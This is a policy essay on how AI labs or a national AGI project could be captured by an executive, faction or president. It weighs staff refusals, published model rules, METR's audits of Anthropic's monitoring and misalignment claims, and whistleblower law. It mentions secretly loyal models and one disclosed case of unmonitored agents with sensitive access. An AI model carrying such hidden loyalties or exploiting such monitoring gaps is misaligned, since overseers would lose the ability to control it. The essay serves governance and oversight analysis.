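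Since that workshop, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, has studied Anthropic's automation of its own research using extensive non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

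At the end of 2026, the premise that companies would do as their heads ordered holds for only some orders. A captured chief executive could probably withhold a model from a rival faction, accept a government's terms or give allies early access, because these decisions look like ordinary business and need few people. Secretly redirecting the training of a leading model would still require help from so many staff that someone would be likely to notice. That protection would weaken if AI agents became reliable enough to replace those staff, and agents' success rate on OpenAI's tasks doubled in seven months.

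### Whether worried employees should stay or leave

Employees can raise an alarm when they leave, as two did in 2026. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk surged afterwards, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026). By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

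Neither of them alleged that anyone had captured their company, but an employee who suspected a capture would face the same choice between resigning publicly and staying to resist.

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). The obvious objection is that the people who follow this advice are the ones most likely to refuse a dangerous order. In the earlier example, suppose departures cut each remaining person's chance of refusing and telling an outsider from 5% to 1%. The chance that an order needing 50 people goes ahead without anyone doing so would rise from 8% to 61% (0.99⁵⁰). In this example, losing conscientious staff would weaken the check almost as much as automating nine tenths of the work.

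The objection assumes that the chief executive would ask the safety-minded staff to help. A careful executive would give sensitive work to someone else, and they might never hear about it. Meanwhile, they would have helped build the models and made the company look more responsible. A resignation is public, whereas an objection inside the company may go no further than a manager.

But people can resign only once, and they soon lose touch with what the lab is doing. Someone in Robinson's old job can notice when a safety report leaves something out, which a former employee can't do a year later. The case for staying seems stronger when the risk is capture, at least for staff in security, training and safety reporting, because a captor would have trouble avoiding their work. They would be a better check if they agreed in advance which orders they would refuse. OpenAI's staff organised within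 days in 2023, although they did so to bring a chief executive back.

### Published rules and shared approval

Labs can train their models to refuse some orders, even from the lab's own leaders. Forethought recommends publishing rules that require AI systems to obey the law and forbid them to help anyone get around a lab's security or create secret loyalties. If the rules worked, an AI workforce would refuse some of the orders that the people it replaced would have refused.

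Under the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude should not help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's generally available models, and the company says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A captured executive would probably prefer an internal model with fewer limits.

Rules of this kind are hard to write because, as Forethought points out, laws, norms and instructions often conflict, and some steps towards seizing power look like ordinary lobbying. Strict rules could also make models less useful, which would give an executive a respectable reason to relax them. Whoever controls training can change what a model refuses to do, so published rules help most when outsiders can check that the model used inside the lab still follows them.

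Shared approval would make it harder for an executive to act alone. Forethought suggests that labs record every use of models without the usual safety limits, or require several people to approve access to them. Different teams would handle different stages of development, and more than one person would review the code. These controls must apply to the most senior executives because they are best placed to demand an exception.

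Records of an executive's actions are of little use if only the executive's subordinates read them. Anthropic's trustees or the safety committee of OpenAI's Foundation would be better readers because the chief executive cannot dismiss them. They would need technical staff to interpret the records.

Anthropic already monitors its internal use of AI. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes automated checks of past activity, reviews of code changes and tools that block some actions. But the report also discloses an instance of what Mowshowitz's list of its contents calls "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Nobody has suggested this was deliberate. If a gap can open by accident at a lab that is trying to monitor its agents, an executive might find one too.

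Controls can help even if a determined chief executive could remove them. Forethought argues that many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so modest obstacles could prevent many attempts. Removing a control also takes time and requires an explanation, which gives others a chance to ask questions.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

Outside auditors could look for secret loyalties and check whether a lab has more capable models than it admits. Forethought wants auditors to have access to a model's internal workings, its training data and ideally the code that produced both. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic show how much outside reviewers have been able to do so far.

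METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, examined Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, rather than because of its safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

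METR saw an internal version of the report that included examples Anthropic had withheld from the public. Those examples led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. People who could read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much.

The reviewers also had limited information, since they relied entirely on Anthropic's report, and they described their review as "relatively lightweight". If an executive had kept something out of the report, the reviewers would have had little chance of finding it. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but a captured company might have used the veto.

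Anthropic claims in its report that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment", which would presumably include secret loyalties, is low. This is the part of the report closest to capture, but the argument for it takes up less than a page, while the argument that severe misalignment has not arisen unnoticed throughout Anthropic's models takes up about twelve. That balance may fairly reflect the risks in 2026, when a secret loyalty would still need many people's help, but such a short argument leaves outsiders with little to check.

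METR's access has since improved. In its November review of automated research, Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the redactions affected the findings. In mid-October, Anthropic also began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk assessment team. Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026).

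Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, thinks the comparison is badly wrong. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives them. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

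The most serious of these complaints for the risk of capture is that Anthropic can end METR's access. A captured chief executive could send the evaluators away, which a bank cannot do to its regulator. But people would notice if METR suddenly had to leave, as long as it was free to tell them, so the evaluators could help raise an alarm even though they cannot stop anything themselves. Their social ties are a problem mainly if they make METR slow to suspect people it knows.

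Even with better access, auditors need something definite to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that labs rarely make structured, standard safety claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that nobody has settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Some safeguards against capture are easier to audit than a model's goals. For example, an evaluator doesn't need to know a restricted model's goals to check whether two people approved each use of it.

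### Giving more people access

Secret capabilities are less dangerous if several independent groups have similar ones. Forethought recommends sharing the ability to do AI research with a lab's employees and auditors, and sharing strategic advice much more widely, including with all political parties. Hacking capabilities should go first to those who protect important systems. Military capabilities should not spread widely, but several government bodies should oversee them.

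In spring 2026 Anthropic did something similar with an earlier version of Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company kept it from the general public but let selected organisations, including Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase, use it for defensive work. This let them fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model, and it meant that people outside Anthropic also knew what Mythos could do.

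But Anthropic still chose who got access, and a captured chief executive could leave out the organisations most likely to resist. Agreeing on a rule in advance, or letting someone outside the company help choose the recipients, would reduce that danger. Wider access also adds risk, because every new user is another possible source of theft or misuse. Forethought proposes sharing the most dangerous capabilities with a few trusted parties who watch one another, rather than leaving them with a single holder or releasing them generally.

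### Whistleblower law in California and the EU

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to retaliate against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and report to their officers and directors every quarter on the concerns raised through it. If an employee accuses an officer or director, that person does not receive the report, so a complaint about a chief executive could reach the board without going through the chief executive.

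The act's special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who noticed something odd in a training run might have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal. The act also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, in one of a few listed ways. An employee who learned that the chief executive was secretly taking orders from a faction would have trouble showing that this met the definition. Reports to journalists are not protected.

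An employee could instead report that the company had broken its own published safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to follow. This works only if the framework covers what insiders may do with a model. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts that Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, has criticised Anthropic because the framework it wrote for compliance has no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Amodei defends the framework as necessary for flexibility. OpenAI's equivalent also has little on internal use.

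When Forethought wrote in April 2025, labs had no duty to disclose what their internal models could do. SB 53 now requires large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and the companies write them, but a false one could expose the company to a penalty of up to $1 million, and an employee who knew it was false would have something specific to report. This protection may not last. Mowshowitz describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic that would have replaced significant parts of state AI law with federal rules.

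The EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It covers more kinds of workers than SB 53, including contractors and former employees. It requires companies with at least 50 workers to set up internal reporting channels, and it lets people go straight to the authorities. It can also protect someone who goes to the press, for instance if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger to the public is imminent. The European AI Office, which enforces the act's rules for general-purpose models, has run a secure and anonymous reporting tool since November 2025.

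The European rules would be less help to someone in San Francisco, where much of the sensitive work takes place. The directive works through member states' national laws, which an American employee who lost a job might find hard to use against an American employer. The AI Act also deals mainly with models that companies offer in Europe, so it might not cover a model that only a chief executive and a few allies use.

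## Several tightly controlled labs compared with one national project

Even if all five premises are true, they do not show that a national project would be safer than several labs, because someone could capture the project's leaders too. An argument for replacing the labs with a national project also needs the premise that the project would be at least as hard to capture as the labs a captor would otherwise need to capture.

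### What a single project would remove

In their 2024 research note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson describe three ways in which merging the Western labs would concentrate power, one of which is that the merged project would have no Western rivals. It would have more resources than any single lab, and fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its wrongdoing, which would probably also make secret loyalties easier to hide. Competition also gives labs a commercial reason to promise that their systems do not favour their developers, and a monopoly would lack that reason.

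People outside the project would probably get worse AI as well. Competing labs have to sell good models quickly and cheaply or lose customers. A monopoly would still want revenue, but it could sell an older model at a high price and keep the newest for itself. People outside the project would then be less able to resist whoever ran it.

A merged project would also be closer to the government. Any frontier developer will work with officials, but several labs would have to share the president's attention and the state's other resources. A single project would get more of both, and the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

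Hadshar and Davidson consider rules that might reduce these dangers. The project could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and the law could forbid it from lobbying or investing in media companies. They expect such rules to hold up less well than competition between labs. A lab that stops selling good models loses business to its rivals, whoever runs it, while a national project that stops sharing its models only breaks a policy, which its leaders or their political allies might be able to change. Hadshar and Davidson had not seen a plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

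The argument for several competing labs is stronger for access than for exposing misconduct. Labs need money, so they sell access to their models. A lab that suspects a rival has been captured gains less by saying so, and it can't see what the rival does with an unreleased model. Competition can also help whoever has captured a lab, because a chief executive in a close race can more easily justify skipping a safety review.

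Hadshar and Davidson find the overall choice very unclear, but their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They say the harm depends on how concentrated power would be without a merger. A merger would change less if three people would otherwise effectively direct all the leading labs than if hundreds of people would have a say. They also think that whether either arrangement is done well or badly matters more than the number of projects. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, and someone who thinks it is much higher might accept more concentrated power to reduce racing.

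Other opponents of centralisation argue that a single project would be dangerous even if nobody captured it, because everyone else would depend on its goodwill. Most people behave decently partly because they need others' cooperation, and leaders who no longer needed it would feel less pressure to behave well. Such a project would also attract people who want power. Two or three projects would reduce these problems, but their leaders could still collude.

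### Counting the people a captor would need

Adding up the smallest controlling group at each private lab gives a rough total. The table covers the leading labs, Alphabet, Anthropic and OpenAI, and then adds SpaceX and Meta.

| What the captor wants to control | Fewest people, by formal power |
| --- | --- |
| Any one of the five labs | 1 |
| Any one of the three leading labs | 2 |
| Two of the three leading labs | 5 |
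| All three leading labs | About 10 |
| All five labs | About 12 |

Twelve people is a very small number for companies worth trillions of dollars, but the count is a poor measure of how hard the companies are to capture. A captor who only wants orders that take effect at once might need just the three leading chief executives. Lasting control would probably require more than twelve people. The twelve belong to separate groups, some of whose leaders dislike each other, and any of them could go to the police or the press. A captor who won over all twelve would still need staff to carry out orders and judges not to intervene.

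In a national project, the president would appoint the head of an agency, who would appoint the project's director. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), on a directive about AI in national security, describes a similar chain of command from voters through the president to the military. Three officials in a chain are easier to capture than a committee of three, because the person at the top can replace the other two. The president alone is therefore the smallest controlling group. A captured director could misuse the models only until someone higher up noticed.

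The hundreds of members of Congress could obstruct a national project, but a captor would not need any of them to direct it. A majority in either chamber could refuse new money, but the data centres and models already paid for would remain. To restrict the project over the president's veto, Congress would need two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Removing the president would also take 67 senators, so 34 could keep a captured president in office.

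Secrecy can reduce this oversight to a handful of people. By the summer of 1944, officials had told only about seven members of Congress that the Manhattan Project was building an atomic bomb. The Bush administration likewise briefed only a few members on its warrantless surveillance after 2001. The surveillance continued even after one of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president in July 2003 that he could not properly evaluate the programme because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer.

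Staff might also be a weaker check in a national project than at private labs. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of whom did not know what they were building. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience before the atomic bombs fell on Japan. Employees of AI labs can talk to journalists and move to a rival, but employees of a secret project could go to prison for talking to journalists and would have no rival to join.

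Comparing one president with ten people in business still exaggerates how much harder it would be to capture the labs. Presidents serve fixed terms, and journalists and opponents watch them more closely than they watch Anthropic's trustees, so a private faction might find the ten easier to win over.

### Presidents, chief executives and outsiders

The comparison depends heavily on who wants control.

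| Who seeks control | Several private labs | One national project |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The head of a lab or project | Can start at once, but rivals and the government can respond | Can start at once, but the agency head or president can dismiss the director |
| A private faction | Has to win over separate companies | Has to win over the director or senior officials |
| The president | Has to pressure each company, and courts can intervene | Can order the director to act |

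The two arrangements differ most when a president wants advanced AI for personal ends, even if no outsider has captured them. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, and the government spent months in court over its attempts to punish the company. In a national project, the defence secretary or the president could have told the director to drop the restrictions. The director could refuse or resign, but a replacement might agree.

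A national project would do more to restrain an ambitious chief executive. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) favours a government-led project in a scenario where the first project to build AGI becomes so powerful that it effectively governs the world. It argues that corporate governance was not designed to control political power. A chief executive could outwit the board, collude with it or start ignoring it.

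The same research note contains a good argument for private labs. A private company is less likely than a government project to dominate the world, because its government has far more force and can take it over. A government project has no such check at home, so other countries would have to restrain it.

Measures against one of these dangers can make the other worse. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said that audits for secret loyalties could stop a company from staging a coup, but could also stop a well-meaning company from building in a way to switch off its models if a government used them to seize power. Government oversight of labs also restrains companies while giving officials more control. Asked whether to trust companies or governments more, Hadshar said there was no robust answer.

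### How many labs a captor needs

If a captor needs only one frontier model to do lasting harm, having several labs gives them more chances to get one. People who worry about misaligned AI similarly argue that each project is another chance to build something dangerous, and that one failure may be enough if attacking is easier than defending. The counterargument is that one responsible lab can help everyone, for example by exposing a danger that the others missed. If the only project were captured or careless, nobody could do that.

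But if rivals can match or expose a captured lab, the captor has to control most of the labs. The table applies the earlier invented risks (10% for each lab, half of it shared) to three labs.

| What the captor needs | Chance of success with three labs |
| --- | --- |
| Any one lab | 19% |
| The leading lab | 10% |
| Two of the three | 6% |
| All three | 5% |

A national project is safer only if its own risk is below the figure in the relevant row. If it were as hard to capture as each lab, it would roughly halve the risk in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second, and double it in the last.

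Which row applies depends on whether the leader's advantage lasts longer than a captor needs to turn it into lasting power. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario in which the leading company's two strongest rivals are only one month behind. Those rivals would have similar models before a captor who needs three months could finish, but not before one who needs two weeks.

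Automated research could make a short lead much more valuable. If AI let the leader make progress ten times as fast as now, a rival one month behind would be missing progress that takes ten months at today's pace. The captor might use that advantage to sabotage the rival and make the lead permanent.

OpenAI and Google were less than a month behind Anthropic's best public model in early December 2026. The models of that time could not give anyone lasting power within a month, so someone seeking it would probably have had to capture most of the leading labs. Having several labs was therefore a real protection. That could change if one lab kept a much better model private or automated its research well before the others.

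Governments could try to limit the leading lab's lead. Forethought suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. The leader might also have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power, a measure that takes account of better algorithms. This rule would limit the lead to about a year if the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, or six months if it grows a hundredfold. Both limits are much longer than the gap in December 2026, so the rule would matter only if one lab pulled far ahead. Selling the weights would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

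### Legal checks on a public project

Supporters of a national project can argue that Congress could give it stronger checks than any company has. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether the government should centralise AI development but describes how it might limit the dangers if it did. A civilian board of technical experts would have legal authority to approve or forbid training larger models and using them inside the project. Its most consequential decisions would need a supermajority. Any staff member could trigger a pause, but one longer than an hour would need a senior official's approval. A special inspector general could audit the project.

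No lab has a board whose powers Congress wrote into law. A chief executive could not abolish such a board, but the president might be able to dismiss all its members. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the members much like the five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve. It did not fully define the executive power that makes an official removable, but a board that decides what a government AI project may do would probably exercise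 that power.

Congress can still require a quorum, a supermajority and the Senate's consent to new members, but the effect of these rules would depend on their exact wording. Suppose a board of five needs four votes to approve a new model, and the president dismisses two opponents. The remaining three cannot approve the model until the Senate confirms a replacement. If the law instead required four fifths of the members present and set no quorum, the three could approve it the same day. And if the board needed four votes to order a halt, dismissing two members would leave it unable to stop the project.

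The proposed board's narrow remit is also a bigger problem for preventing capture than for preventing accidents. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board as far as possible to technical safety and leave strategic uses of AI to others, partly to keep the board itself from becoming too powerful. The board could approve a model as safe and then have no say if the president used that model against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse treats the wider danger of concentrated power as outside the paper's scope.

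Inspectors general are vulnerable too. They can demand records and hear from whistleblowers, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

A public project would at least have to obey constitutional limits, such as those on searches and punishing speech, which mostly do not bind private companies. This is an advantage if courts can find out what the project is doing. A board with binding authority is a weaker argument for a public project, because Congress could create one without taking over the labs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already licenses privately owned power plants. A president could dismiss the members of a similar AI commission, but still could not give orders to the labs' staff.

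### An international project with several vetoes

A single project would also be harder to capture if it were shared among governments. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher Will MacAskill describes one version modelled on Intelsat, an organisation that governments created in 1964 to run communications satellites. It would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the work.

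The United States would have 52% of the votes and could decide most matters alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into a model or whether to deploy it, would need two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founding governments. A captor would therefore have to win over at least six of those governments to pass a major decision, and any four could block it.

MacAskill adds physical protections in case the United States tries to take over. Each of the nine founding countries would hold part of the encrypted model weights, if that proves technically possible, and decrypting them would require six of the nine. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could use kill switches to shut down any of them. These protections are harder to cancel than a policy. But a model has to be decrypted to run, so once the founding countries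 had approved one, only the kill switches might stop an American president from seizing a running copy.

In theory, this makes an international project much harder to misuse than a national one, and perhaps harder to misuse than three private labs. But it would also be a monopoly, so if enough members agreed to something dangerous, no rival could expose it. Allied governments often share intelligence and react to the same emergencies, so six of them might not decide independently. MacAskill supports the idea only tentatively, and his doubts include bureaucracy, poor decisions and power being more concentrated than it would be with well-regulated private labs. The plan also requires the American government to give up some control over its most valuable technology.

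### Whether the labs would stay separate

Having several private labs protects against capture only while the labs remain separate. A president who wanted to control them could first merge or nationalise them, and then use the resulting project.

Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act might let the government force companies to accept its contracts and control who receives advanced chips. These powers could end frontier training outside a government project without formal nationalisation, though lawyers disagree about whether the act grants such broad powers. The government could also increase its influence gradually. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* argues that nationalisation usually begins with measures such as share purchases, subsidies and dependence on public contracts, and that, by this definition, it has already begun.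 Senior officials have reportedly discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

Some people want the government to nationalize the labs for reasons unrelated to capture. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that both labs began as a response to the dangers of corporate AI and then gave in to the same market incentives. Investors have since welcomed Anthropic's shares, so the market has not rejected that lab, but a fall in the market could revive the idea.

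The possibility of a merger weakens the case for several labs, since a captor might then need to capture only the president. But a merger would be hard to hide, and the companies could challenge it. In April 1952 President Truman ordered the seizure of most American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later. Separate labs would give judges, legislators and staff some time to respond before the president controlled the models. The president could misuse an existing national project without first having to carry out a visible merger.

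A merger isn't inevitable either. Forethought points out that rising training costs may leave fewer labs but still more than one, since a second lab can still make money if the market is worth more than twice the cost of developing AGI. Governments can also get much of what they want without a merger, through contracts.

### Central control over part of the work

Some proposals put only part of AI development under central control. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a project that trains and tests the basic models but has to share them with private companies, which adapt and sell them. The project would have less power over how people use AI. But every company would build on the same model, so a secret loyalty in it could spread to all their products.

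The AI Futures Project's Plan A, published in July 2026, would keep several developers but slow them all down. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, force labs to be more open and spread power across more companies and countries. Under the plan, the United States and China would put almost all AI chips into data centres that both countries could inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that existing companies would keep training models there, up to a capability limit that both governments would raise together, while AI systems from other companies and countries would monitor for suspicious behaviour.

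This would deal with two weaknesses of the current arrangement, because rivals could see what a captured lab was doing and no lab could get far ahead. It would also give governments control over every lab's chips. A captured American president could not raise the limit for American labs without China noticing, but could threaten to cut off any lab's chips. The plan therefore protects better against a captured chief executive than against a captured president, unless courts or Congress could stop the president from withholding chips.
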